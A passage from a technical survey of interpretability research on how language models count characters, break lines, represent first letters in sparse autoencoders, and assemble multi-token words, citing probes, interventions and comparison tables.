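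Linear probes recovered the correct count almost perfectly from Llama-3.2-1B's layers. Venkatesh concludes that a late feed-forward network overwrites this count with a fixed wrong number. He tested this by replacing that network's output with zeros in both Llama models. In the larger model, he also tried replacing it with the network's average output on lists of different words.

| Words in the list | 1B, original | 1B, zeros | 3B, zeros | 3B, average |
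|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

The network clearly affects the answer, but removing it doesn't reveal a correct count. In the 1B model, removing it corrects no errors and makes the one correct answer, for 8 words, wrong. In the 3B model, replacing its output with the average brings the answers closer, and those for 8, 9 and 11 words are correct. But that average comes from lists of 10 different words, for which this model answers 11, so the replacement itself may produce the two 11s in the last column.

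It is also doubtful that there was a usable count to overwrite. In the 1B model, the logit lens showed 12 as the leading number just before the network for every list of 8 to 15 words. The probes used only 13 prompts with repeated words, and they may have detected the length of the prompt rather than a count of apples, because each additional "apple" also made the prompt one token longer. This objection applies less to Garcia's main test, because he varied the length of the passage separately from the number of objects.

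### Why writing the letters out helps

Every model in Xu and Ma's study did better when asked to reason in writing before answering, and GPT-4o's score rose from 82.4% to nearly 100%. A model that first writes "s t r a w b e r r y" makes each letter a separate token, which it can then read like any other text. All three r's then have the same embedding, so the model can match them without relying on information about letters in the embedding of "berry".

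The model can also write a running total, such as "r, 1" and later "r, 2". It then only has to add one at each step and can copy the last total as its answer. Separating the letters in the question helps the model retrieve and match them, but it must still add up the matches before it writes its first token. This would explain why Xu and Ma's forced tokenization didn't help while written reasoning did.

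Training on such reasoning helps less broadly. After Xu and Ma trained Llama 3 on worked examples of letter counting, its accuracy on that task rose from 34.6% to 70.4%, but its accuracy at counting the distinct letters in a word fell from 57.8% to 35.0%. Models trained on code solved the counting tasks more dependably when asked to write a Python program, because the program works on the characters directly.

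Writing out the letters doesn't guarantee a correct count. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* includes an answer from a model that was asked to count the r's in "strawberry" step by step. It spelled the word correctly, with hyphens between the letters, then wrote that it saw one r, and then answered two. It never marked the individual r's or kept a running total.

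## How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters to break lines

Breaking lines at a fixed width requires a model to count characters, but the model only has to put the break in the right place, whereas in letter counting it has to state a number. Source code, emails and court rulings often have such breaks, so the task is common in training text. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which Wes Gurnee, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published in October 2025, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku does it. The paper follows character information from the token embeddings to the output and tests two of the steps with interventions.

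### A line of 50 characters

Suppose a program has wrapped a text at 50 characters. The prompt doesn't mention this width, so the model has to infer it from the earlier lines, which are 49 and 47 characters long in the study's main example. The current line ends with "atomic number 13, also called" and has 42 characters so far, which leaves room for 8 more. Whether the line should break depends on the length of the next word, which isn't in the text yet. That word is "aluminum", which takes up 9 characters with its space, so the model should predict a line break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which takes up 4 characters with its space and fits.

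The finished lines don't determine the width exactly. The first has 49 characters and would have had 53 with the next word, "the", so the width must be between 49 and 52. If it is 51 or 52, "aluminum" would still fit, so even a perfect calculation from these two lines would leave some uncertainty about the line break. Haiku gives the break a probability of 0.79.

For larger tests, Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

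### Token length in the embedding

The model has to get a token's length from its embedding. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, showed that a linear regression can predict the length from an embedding *x*:

length ≈ *w* · *x* + *b*

He describes the fit as very clean with extreme tokens excluded, such as one made of 512 spaces. The regression has far fewer weights than the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, so it can't just memorize their lengths. A single direction would be convenient for measuring lines, because adding two vectors would also add the lengths they encode.

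Informal tests of whether models use this direction have given conflicting results. A reader of Nanda's post erased it from the embeddings of Pythia-70M, a very small open model, and saw little or no effect on line breaking. Adding the direction had no clear effect either. In reply, another researcher reported that intervening on it had a large effect in a different model, which ended lines after 80 characters. Both suspected that a model may have several directions for length, in which case erasing one would leave the others.

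In Haiku, token length takes up several directions. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for each length from 1 to 14 characters and applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the probe vectors. PCA subtracts the average from a set of vectors and finds the directions along which they vary most, much as SVD does. The vectors for the 14 lengths lie roughly on a circle and also move back and forth along a third direction. These three directions account for 70% of the variance. A linear regression can still predict length from such a curve if longer tokens tend to lie further along some direction.

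### Adding up the line

The count that Haiku needs is the number of characters since the last line break, including the current token. After the model's second layer, a linear probe predicts it with an R² of 0.985. This measure compares the probe's errors with the spread of the true values:

R² = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the true counts)

An R² of 0.985 would mean a typical error of about 5 characters if the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, because their variance would be about 1,875 and the typical error would be √(0.015 × 1,875). A second kind of probe, which chooses among 150 possible counts, also has a typical error of 5. Ending the example line with "aluminum" instead of "tin" makes it 5 characters longer, so the early count is too coarse for close decisions, but it becomes more precise over the next layers.

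Attention heads do most of this counting, and their effect on the count is about four times that of the feed-forward networks. No head adds up the characters one by one. Each makes a rough estimate from the number of tokens and then corrects it for their length. The main steps for one head in the first layer are as follows:

1. For about the first four tokens of a line, the head attends to the last line break. Since a token averages about four characters, its output during this time points towards a count of 4 × 4 = 16.
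2. After that, it spreads its attention over recent tokens, up to about eight of them. When the line break is out of range, the line must have at least 4 + 8 = 12 tokens, and the output points towards 12 × 4 = 48.
3. If the tokens it attends to are longer than average, the head raises the estimate, and if they are shorter, it lowers it.

Other heads switch at different points, so their combined output covers the whole line. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93. The important heads in the second layer refine this estimate, and adding them raises the R² to 0.97.

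### Why the count lies on a curve

Gurnee and colleagues checked whether the character count grows along one direction, as a high R² from a linear probe might suggest. They averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six directions captured 95% of the variance, and within them the averages form a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three.

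A curve keeps neighbouring counts further apart than a straight line does. Layers rescale vectors to a standard size before using them, so a model can't make room for more counts by making the vectors longer. If no vector can be longer than 1, the 150 counts on a straight line must fit between −1 and 1, a length of 2. A circle is longer, and a curve that winds through more dimensions can be longer still.

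| Arrangement of 150 counts | Dimensions | Distance between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 0.013 |
| Circle | 2 | 0.04 |
| Two circles, one turning ten times as fast | 4 | 0.30 |
| A separate direction for each count | 150 | 1.41 |

The third arrangement has two circles, which work like the hands of a clock. The hour hand hardly moves between 10:15 and 10:16, so you need the minute hand to tell those times apart. You need the hour hand to tell 10:15 from 11:15, because the minute hand is in the same place at both. With both circles, neighbouring counts are 22 times as far apart as on the line.

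Giving every count its own direction would separate the counts even better, but it would take 150 dimensions. It would also make 42 as different from 43 as from 140, so a small error in the estimate could lead to any other count, whereas on a curve it leads to a nearby one.

The clock also explains a side effect. The minute hand makes 10:15 look more like 11:15 than like 10:45. Similarly, as two counts in Haiku move apart, the cosine similarity of their vectors falls below zero and then rises again. The researchers got the same ripples in a simulation unrelated to language, in which they placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, made each attract its nearest neighbours and repel the others, and let them settle. We should therefore expect ripples when many ordered values share a few dimensions, so a rippled curve in a model isn't by itself evidence that the model uses it to count.

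### Features that cover the curve

Before finding the curve, the researchers tried probes and interventions and made little progress, partly because their probes targeted mixtures of quantities that the model represents separately. Their breakthrough came from a network that, like a sparse autoencoder, was trained to rewrite hidden states as sums of a few learned components, called features.

Ten of these features respond to the character count. Each is active over a limited range, such as roughly 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, and the ranges widen as the count grows. For most counts, two neighbouring features are active, and their relative strength indicates where the count falls between them. The ten features closely reproduce the averages for all 150 counts, with slight kinks where the curve passes a feature.

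The ranges were nearly the same in networks with different numbers of features, so they probably reflect the model and not just the method. But the larger networks also split some features. Of three features covering counts of about 20 to 45 characters, one was active at all line widths, one mainly in wide text, and one mainly when the line was nearly full.

### Comparing the count with the width

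At each line break, Haiku stores the length of the line that just ended, also on a curve. To compute how much room is left, it must compare this length with the current count. Attention heads are suited to this because they compare vectors. A head multiplies the vector at the current position by one matrix and the vectors at earlier positions by another, and attends most where the dot product of the results is largest.

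On a straight line, this comparison would fail. If the vectors were just the numbers, a count of 49 and a width of 50 would give 49 × 50 = 2,450. A count of 42 and a width of 60 would give 2,520, even though that line has far more room left. On a circle, the dot product depends only on the difference between the two angles:

(cos *a*, sin *a*) · (cos *b*, sin *b*) = cos(*a* − *b*)

It is largest when the angles match. A matrix can first rotate one of the circles so that the angles match when the count is slightly below the width.

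Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that compare the current line's character count with the line width, which they call boundary heads. Before a head's matrices transform them, the vectors for a count and an equal width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the similarity is close to 1, and the best match for each count is a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

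A single boundary head's output is similar with 5 and with 17 characters left, so one head isn't enough to tell these distances apart. Haiku has sets of about three boundary heads, and each head in a set has a different rotation. Their combined output distinguishes all the distances in this range, and two directions capture 92% of its variance.

It is still unknown how Haiku determines a single line width when the earlier lines differ in length. It might use the longest line so far or an average that gives more weight to recent lines.

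### Fitting the next word

In the last step, the model compares the space left on the line with the length of the likely next word. About 90% of the way through the network, these two quantities vary along perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. In the example, a line break is needed before "aluminum" (8 − 9 = −1) but not before "tin" (8 − 4 = 4).

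The researchers found some features that are active only when the expected word is too long to fit on the line, and these raise the probability of a line break. Others are active when the word just fits, and these lower that probability.

The researchers tested the boundary on real text by using it to predict where lines end. Given one position where a line ends and one where it doesn't, it ranked them correctly 91% of the time. Some errors come from wrong guesses about the next word. The test also used the next token's length instead of the next word's, and the researchers didn't study how Haiku handles long words made of several tokens.

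### Changing the count

Two interventions show that Haiku uses the curve. In the first, the researchers erased the main directions representing the character count from one early layer. Haiku's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. As a control, the researchers erased the same number of random directions.

The second intervention replaces the count in the aluminum example. If μ₄₂ is the average hidden state at a count of 42 and μ*c* the average at a count of *c*, the edit is

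*x*′ = *x* − μ₄₂ + μ*c*

The researchers made this change in three neighbouring early layers, at the last two tokens of the prompt. Changing only the six main directions was enough to alter whether Haiku predicted a line break. Substituting a different amount of remaining space in the two directions that the boundary heads write to also changed the prediction. These edits are stronger evidence than the erasure because they shift the prediction in the way the proposed mechanism implies, but the researchers reported them for only one example.

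The researchers also used their understanding of the mechanism to find inputs that make Haiku miscount. Some of the heads that attend from one line break to the previous one also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a block in a common format for listing code changes, where it makes sense to count from that mark. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line lengths made the same heads attend to it and disrupted Haiku's prediction of a line break.

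They then tried 180 different pairs of characters in the same positions. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately, and a line break usually remained the top prediction. A few pairs, mostly ones that occur in code, such as ">>", "}}" and "||", had a large effect. The pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more.

Code symbols could also lower the probability by making the passage look less like wrapped prose. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in a further test, when Haiku was asked directly which of two lines was shorter, its answers were consistent with measuring a line that contains "@@" from that mark onwards.

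### Reproductions in open models

Outside researchers can't examine Haiku's weights, so they have looked for the same mechanism in open models. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, tested whether models predict the line breaks, and trained a linear probe for the character count at every layer.

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Highest R² | Layer | Variance in three directions |
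|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 0.791 | 5 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% (all sizes) | 0.491 | 18 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (all sizes) | 0.363 | 6 | 78.8% |

The results broadly agree with Anthropic's. In most of the models, the average hidden states form a smooth curve ordered by count. In Llama and Gemma 2, individual features again respond to limited ranges that together cover nearly the whole line, and they reproduce the curve well. GPT-2 does worse on every measure. Its largest version breaks lines correctly only 19.7% of the time, far less often than the smaller Pythia-410M. Sinii and Balagansky suspect the training data is responsible, but they didn't vary it.

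They also found differences from Haiku. The count was never clearest in the first two layers, whereas the probe on Haiku already worked very well after its second layer. Three directions were usually enough to describe the curve, compared with six in Haiku. This may be partly because they used a single line width, while Anthropic's data mixed widths from 15 to 150.

They also report that the curve turns clockwise in some models and counterclockwise in others. This difference is an artifact of PCA, because the sign of each direction is arbitrary and flipping one sign reverses the rotation.

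The probe scores are also weaker evidence of character counting than they seem, because counting tokens alone could produce a high score. Suppose token lengths are independent, with a mean of 4.5 characters and a standard deviation of 2.5. Halfway through a 150-character line, a prediction based only on the number of tokens would be off by about √17 × 2.5, or 10 characters. Over the whole line, such predictions would have an R² of about 0.94, which is higher than any of the open models achieved but lower than Haiku's 0.985. The open models' scores therefore don't show that they count characters and not just tokens.

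The scores don't predict performance either. Pythia-160M has a slightly higher R² than Pythia-410M but predicts far fewer line breaks. The accuracy figures cover only the places where a break belongs, so they don't penalize breaks elsewhere.

### Erasing and repairing the curve in Llama

Sinii and Balagansky describe their probe results as correlational. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested causation by intervening on Llama-3.1-8B. They too found the count most clearly in layer 5, with an R² of 0.86 and 96.8% of the variance in three directions. Erasing these directions sharply increased the errors at every width they tested, while erasing three random directions had little or no effect.

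They then tested whether a cleaner curve would improve line breaking. They trained one set of small additions to the model's weights to predict line breaks, and another only to make layer 5's representation of the character count follow an ideal helix. They measured error as the number of characters between the model's break and the correct width, for widths up to 300.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Average error | Fit to an ideal helix (R²) |
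|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| Trained to predict line breaks | 4.6 | 0.73 |
| Trained only to follow the helix | 7.3 | 0.93 |

Training on the helix nearly halved the error, even though the model got no feedback on its line breaks. But copying only the improved helix from either trained model into the original only lowered the error to 12.9, so most of the benefit must come from other changes made in training. Training on line breaks reduced the error even more and hardly changed the helix. Llama needs the helix to break lines, but imprecision in the helix doesn't seem to be the main cause of its errors.

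Todd and colleagues also mention a study that found similar circuitry in a countdown task, where a model tracks how much room is left before it reaches a target length. The mechanism may therefore track other kinds of length besides character counts.

### Is word length in the embedding or not?

Haiku's line breaking depends on token lengths that the embeddings supply. Yet Acharya and colleagues found that a linear probe predicts a word's length little or no better than the set of letters in the word does. The probe was 0.3 percentage points better when it used the word's last token and 4.8 points worse when it used the average of all the word's tokens.

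These results conflict much less than they seem to, because a word's length can often be inferred from its set of letters. Counting the different letters gives the right length for "cat" (three) and "garden" (six). It fails only for words with repeated letters, such as "letter", which has six letters but only four different ones. Suppose the letter set gives the right length for 60% of words and the probe is also right for 60%. The probe's margin over the letter set is then zero, even though guessing among the seven lengths from three to nine would be right only about 14% of the time. The finding means that the probe detected nothing about length beyond what the letters imply, so the vectors may still contain information about length.

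The reverse problem arises when testing for a letter, which is why Sato and Sasano matched token lengths. Length and letters each help predict the other, so the information they share is attributed to whichever one is the baseline.

The measures also differ, because Acharya and colleagues count only exact answers, while R² depends on how far off the wrong answers are. If token lengths are spread evenly from three to nine characters, a probe that is exactly right half the time and off by one the other half has an accuracy of 50% but an R² of 0.875. Near misses matter less in a line than in a single word, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. If the estimate for each of ten tokens is randomly one character too high or too low, the total is typically off by about three characters, not ten.

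Repeating Nanda's regression with the letter set as a baseline would show whether embeddings store length separately from letters. Line breaking doesn't require separate storage, since attention heads can add up lengths that are only implied by the letters.

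## First-letter features found by sparse autoencoders

The features that tile the character count in Haiku came from a network much like a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a popular tool for breaking hidden states into parts. An SAE learns its features without labels, and researchers usually work out what each one represents from the text on which it is most active. These interpretations are hard to check because for most features there are no known correct answers to compare them with. First letters are an exception, since every token made of English letters has exactly one. Researchers can therefore count how often a feature that seems to mean "starts with s" is active on the wrong tokens and how often it is inactive on the right ones.

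### Training an SAE

The encoder of an SAE turns a hidden state *x* into a list of activations *f*, one for each feature. The decoder then tries to rebuild the hidden state by adding up the features' directions in proportion to their activations:

*f* = ReLU(*W*enc *x* + *b*enc)

*x̂* = *W*dec *f* + *b*dec

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a feature is either silent or active to some positive degree. The columns of *W*dec are the directions. An SAE has many more features than the hidden state has values, so it could rebuild its input in countless uninformative ways. Training therefore also has to keep most features silent. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for SAEs, write the standard objective as

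loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ |*f*ᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. A larger λ makes the SAE sparser. TopK SAEs have no penalty and instead keep only the *k* most active features for each input. For both kinds, the usual measure of sparsity is the average number of features active on a token.

### A search for 26 letters

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) mainly tested SAEs that Google DeepMind had trained on Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 or 65,000 features each. Joseph Bloom, one of the researchers, had earlier found first-letter directions in GPT-J's embeddings. Each prompt contains examples such as *tartan has the first letter: T* and ends with *dog has the first letter:*, to which the model should answer D. The SAE's input is the hidden state at "dog".

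The researchers used logistic regression to train a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens, as the ground truth, and tested the probes and the SAEs on the remaining 20%. For each letter, they picked the SAE feature whose encoder weights had the highest cosine similarity with the probe. Usually one or two features stood out. Picking the feature that best predicted the letter by itself gave nearly identical results.

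No SAE matched the probes' average F1 score. In very sparse SAEs, the letter features had high precision and low recall, so they were usually right when active but missed many tokens. In SAEs with many active features, the letter features had high recall and low precision. Average F1 was highest with about 25 to 50 active features in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best number also depended on the letter, and features for rare letters such as z did best in the sparsest SAEs.

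The probes had an advantage over the sparse autoencoder features because they learned from labels. This might explain why the features scored lower, but it doesn't explain why a feature with high precision misses particular words.

### The word "short"

In one SAE from layer 3, feature 6510 appears to detect tokens that start with "s", with an F1 of 0.81. Yet it does not activate on " short", a token that the probe classifies correctly and the model can spell. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", such as "short" and "SHORT", activates instead.

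The direction of feature 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the s probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But feature 1085 is about five times as active, so it adds roughly as much of the s direction as feature 6510 would. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the feature for the word has absorbed part of the feature for the letter.

They then tested whether the model uses the absorbed part. They set one feature at a time to zero and measured how far the score of the correct letter fell relative to the average score of the other 25. To avoid other changes, they added back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Removing feature 1085 lowered the difference by more than 6, while removing any other feature lowered it by well under 0.5. When they first took the s direction out of feature 1085 and then removed what was left, the effect disappeared, so it comes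 from the s component and not from anything else the feature encodes about "short". The test measures only scores, not whether the model went on to name a wrong letter.

### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Suppose the hidden state of an ordinary s word is (1, 0), where the first value stands for "starts with s". The hidden state of "short" is (1, 1), where the second value stands for the word itself. An SAE with two features can represent both kinds of hidden state perfectly in two ways:

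| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the "starts with s" feature | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Direction of the "short" feature | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Features active on another s word | 1 | 1 |
| Features active on "short" | 2 | 1 |
| Total for 20 other s words and 5 occurrences of "short" | 30 | 25 |

The encoder needs only the weights (1, −1) for the "starts with s" feature to keep it inactive on "short". They give 1 for the hidden state (1, 0) and 0 for (1, 1). The reconstruction error is zero in both columns, so only the sparsity penalty differs, and it is lower with absorption. It is also lower if every direction must have length 1, as is common in SAE training, because the "short" feature then needs an activation of √2 (about 1.41), compared with a total of 2 without absorption.

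The absorption that produces this saving also lowers recall. The "starts with s" feature is never wrong when active, but it misses 5 of the 25 s words.

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorbing only part of the direction already helps. If the word's feature absorbs a share δ of the letter's direction, the average penalty is

*p*(both) × (2 − δ) + *p*(letter only)

where *p*(both) is the probability of "short" and *p*(letter only) that of any other s word. The penalty falls steadily as δ rises from 0 to 1.

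They also trained SAEs on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only together with another, the SAE learned the pattern in the right-hand column of the table. If the more specific feature sometimes occurred alone, or the strength of the general one varied, absorption was often partial, with the general feature weakly active instead of inactive. An SAE with a fixed limit on active features also showed absorption, since each feature it saves can be used to reduce the error elsewhere.

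Absorption was more common in the wider and sparser Gemma SAEs. A wider SAE has room for more features that each represent a single word, and in a sparser one, turning off the letter feature reduces the training loss more.

Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which an SAE divides a general feature into several specific ones. In a layer-0 SAE, one feature responds to tokens that start with a lower-case l and another to tokens that start with a capital L. Together they cover the letter, and each follows a rule a person can state. To detect splits, the researchers trained probes on the best feature for a letter, then the best two, and so on, and counted a feature as part of a split if adding it raised F1 by more than 0.03. The second feature for L raised F1 by about 0.08, and later ones by less than 0.01. An absorbing feature typically covers only the variants of one word, so adding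 it barely raises F1. The tokens that a "starts with s" feature misses because of absorption follow no obvious rule.

### A standard score

Chanin and colleagues counted a token as absorbed only if the probe classified it correctly, all of the letter's main features were inactive, and removing one other feature, aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including their own for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Their measured rate is probably too low, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several features share the letter's direction. Their method also doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma's 26 layers, because attention has by then moved the first-letter information to the answer position, so removing a feature at the word has little effect.

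Karvonen and colleagues replaced the removal test with a measurement of directions. For each token, they add up how much the letter's main features contribute along the probe direction (*M*) and how much other features contribute (*A*). If *M* is less than the hidden state's own component along the probe, the token's score is

absorption = *A* / (*A* + *M*)

and otherwise it is 0. With full absorption, as in the example of "short", *M* is 0 and the score is 1. If the main feature supplied 0.25 and other features 0.75, the score would be 0.75. The final score is the average over all test tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

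This version works at every layer and includes partial and shared absorption, but it no longer tests whether the model uses the contributions. SAEBench's standard settings count any other feature with a positive contribution, however small, so the score probably includes some accidental overlap between directions.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption, and they were the only design whose score worsened just slightly as the number of features grew. A Matryoshka SAE has nested sets of features, and each set must reconstruct the hidden state without the features outside it. If "starts with s" is in the smallest set and "short" is not, the smallest set can't use "short" to represent the s. But Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the hidden state slightly less well than TopK SAEs at the same sparsity. The results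 for Pythia-160M followed different patterns, perhaps because such a small model represents spelling less well.

### Two designs from 2026

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the SAE. A feature that has a parent can be active only when its parent is. If "short" is a child of "starts with s", silencing the parent would also silence the child, so the SAE no longer gains anything from absorption. But the SAE has to find suitable parent-child pairs during training, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the pairs it learns are unrelated in meaning.

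On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and less than TopK SAEs. They also reconstructed hidden states better than both. Their main drawback is that they have more dead features, which are never or almost never active. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but more absorption than TopK SAEs, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee low absorption.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, drop the assumption that each feature has a single direction. Their SAE, SASA, arranges directions in groups and limits the number of active groups, so using more directions within an active group doesn't count toward the limit. They compared SASA with three other designs on GPT-2 small. Each design had 24,576 directions, with about 120 active per token.

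| Design | Average absorption | Full absorption | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 21.7% | 22.8% | 99.6% |
| BatchTopK | 25.3% | 21.4% | 99.7% |
| Matryoshka | 37.5% | 35.0% | 99.6% |
| SASA | 11.3% | 8.7% | 98.7% |

BatchTopK applies its limit to a whole batch of tokens instead of each token. The reconstruction score is 100% if the language model predicts text as well from the reconstructions as from the original hidden states, and 0% if it predicts only as well as it would with the hidden states replaced by zeros. SASA reduces full absorption by more than half, but its loss in prediction is three to four times as large as that of the other designs.

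SASA's advantage depends on the settings. With 60 active directions, BatchTopK had less absorption than SASA on both measures. Group size had no consistent effect. Reducing the groups from six directions to two raised average absorption from 11.3% to 13.9% in the setting above, but lowered it from 14.9% to 7.7% in a smaller SAE with 30 active directions. On Mistral-7B, SASA had 4.4% full absorption compared with 17.0% for an existing SAE, but the two differed in size, sparsity and amount of training.

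The poor results for Matryoshka conflict with SAEBench and with the Tree SAE study, which also used GPT-2 small and the same number of features. In Dalili and Mahdavi's tests, average absorption in Matryoshka SAEs rose from 17.9% with 60 active features to 52.1% with 240, whereas SAEBench found less absorption when more features were active. The studies used different layers and sparsity levels, and Dalili and Mahdavi counted at most three absorbing features per token, which together had to supply at least 40% of the letter's direction. Any of these differences could change the ranking, so a low score in one study doesn't show that a design generally avoids absorption.

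### Whether the tool is at fault

A feature's top examples can show that it activates on the wrong tokens, but not that it fails to activate on the right ones. Even if all the top examples of feature 6510 started with s, a researcher would not learn from them that the feature doesn't activate on "short". Chanin and colleagues point out that this matters most if someone relies on a feature to detect bias or deception, because the behaviour may be present even when the feature is inactive.

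Misses also make features less reliable for changing a model's behaviour. The researchers switched off the feature for a token's true first letter and set the feature for another letter to its usual level. With the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, this often shifted the model's answer towards the new letter, but the answer changed completely for some tokens and not at all for others. Absorption could explain the failures, since a word's own feature would still supply the original letter, but the researchers didn't test this.

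The evidence mostly suggests that the gaps are a fault of the SAE and not of the model's representation. In the artificial data, the general feature was present in every case by design, but the SAE still learned to leave it out. In Gemma, the probe finds the s of "short" in the same hidden state that the SAE takes as input, and the removal experiment indicates that the model uses it. Absorption also varies between SAEs trained on hidden states from the same layer of the same model.

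The model may still represent "starts with s" less well for some words than for others. The absorption scores include only tokens that the probe classifies correctly, so they can't reveal gaps in the model's own representation. The artificial data also suggest that the two causes can combine. When the general feature had its full strength of 1, the corresponding SAE feature was still weakly active (0.22) alongside the specific one, but when the general feature's strength was 0.75, the corresponding SAE feature was inactive. In a real model, the letter feature may likewise be inactive mainly on words whose first letter the model represents more weakly. One could test this by measuring the s component of the hidden state for all s words and comparing the words that the feature detects with those it misses. For "short", the component appears to be about as strong as usual, but that is only one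 word.

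## How models assemble fragments into words

Llama 2's tokenizer splits " northeastern" into " n"·ort·he·astern, and none of these tokens means "north" or "east". The embedding matrix has no row for the whole word, so the model has to build a vector for it while processing the text. Researchers call this detokenization. It is the reverse of spelling, in which a model has to produce the letters of a single token. GPT-style models process each token using only that token and the ones before it, so a vector for the full word can't form before the word's last token, which is where researchers look for it.

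### Does the last token stand for the word?

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether Llama 2 7B distinguishes words from nonwords. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and shuffled the tokens to make nonwords, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. A probe that classified each hidden state by its nearest neighbours in the training set reached 89% accuracy at the last token, in layer 13 of 32, but only 61% at the second-to-last token of longer words. This gap indicates that the model does more than detect odd token sequences, although the hidden state at the last token can also draw on one more pair of neighbouring tokens.

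They then split single-token words, such as "cats" into ca·ts, and checked which row of the embedding matrix was closest to the hidden state at "ts". In layer 15, the closest row was the one for the original word over 80% of the time, and 93.2% of the words matched in at least one layer. When they introduced typos instead, about 40% of the words still matched the correctly spelled original.

Words that really consist of several tokens have no row to compare with. Kaplan and colleagues therefore took the last token's hidden state and inserted it as a single input vector into a prompt for repeating a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model generated all the word's tokens in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked. These words may be missing from what they call the model's "inner lexicon", or their vectors may be in a form that the model can't use as input.

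A model's vector for a word could represent the word as a unit or merely list its tokens. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence against a list. They trained linear probes on hidden states from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to identify the current token and the ones before it. At the last token of a multi-token word, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers, even for the last token itself. The same happened at the end of names such as "Star Wars", but not at other tokens.

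Feucht and colleagues call this erasure, but the information can't be entirely gone if Llama 2 can often write out the tokens from such a vector. It has probably changed format instead. The drop also doesn't detect words well. The researchers used it to pick out likely units from 500 Wikipedia articles, which gave roughly 1,800 sequences for Llama 2. Of these, 44.9% were multi-token words or names, and they covered less than 2% of all the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama 3, only 5% of the sequences were words or names.

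Kaplan and colleagues propose that attention gathers information from the earlier tokens and that the feed-forward networks then retrieve the word. In two-token words, the second token's attention to the first is high in the initial two or three layers and then falls by up to 90%. To test the retrieval step, the researchers split country names into two tokens and asked the model for each country's capital. It was right 88% of the time. Deleting the feed-forward outputs that resembled the country's name, in about 5% of the layers, lowered its accuracy to 41%, while deleting the same number of random outputs lowered it to 74%.

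### Matched pairs and activation patching

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) located these steps more precisely with activation patching, which runs a model on two inputs and copies one component's output from the first run into the second. If the second run's result moves towards the first's, the component carries information that affects the result. McLaughlin and colleagues used the same method to find their rhyming head.

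The researchers split single-token words in two and used a measure they call canonicity to judge how well the model reassembled them. Canonicity is the cosine similarity, near the end of the network, between the hidden state at the last piece and the hidden state for the same word as one token. The model predicted the same next token as for the intact word 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

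A split that makes sense to a person can be harder for the model. Llama 2 7B handles "advanced" well when it is split as ad·vanced, but after advance·d it predicts "raft" or "iet", as if the d were the start of "draft" or "diet".

Each experiment pairs a successful split with a failed one that shares a token with it:

| Shared token | Successful split | Failed split |
|---|---|---|
| Last | po·or (0.91) | err·or (0.48) |
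| First | fo·lder (0.94) | fo·od (0.51) |

In the first pair, the last position starts with the same embedding, "or", so any difference there must come through attention to the first token. In the second pair, attention brings nearly the same information from "fo", so the difference must come from how the last position processes that information together with its own embedding.

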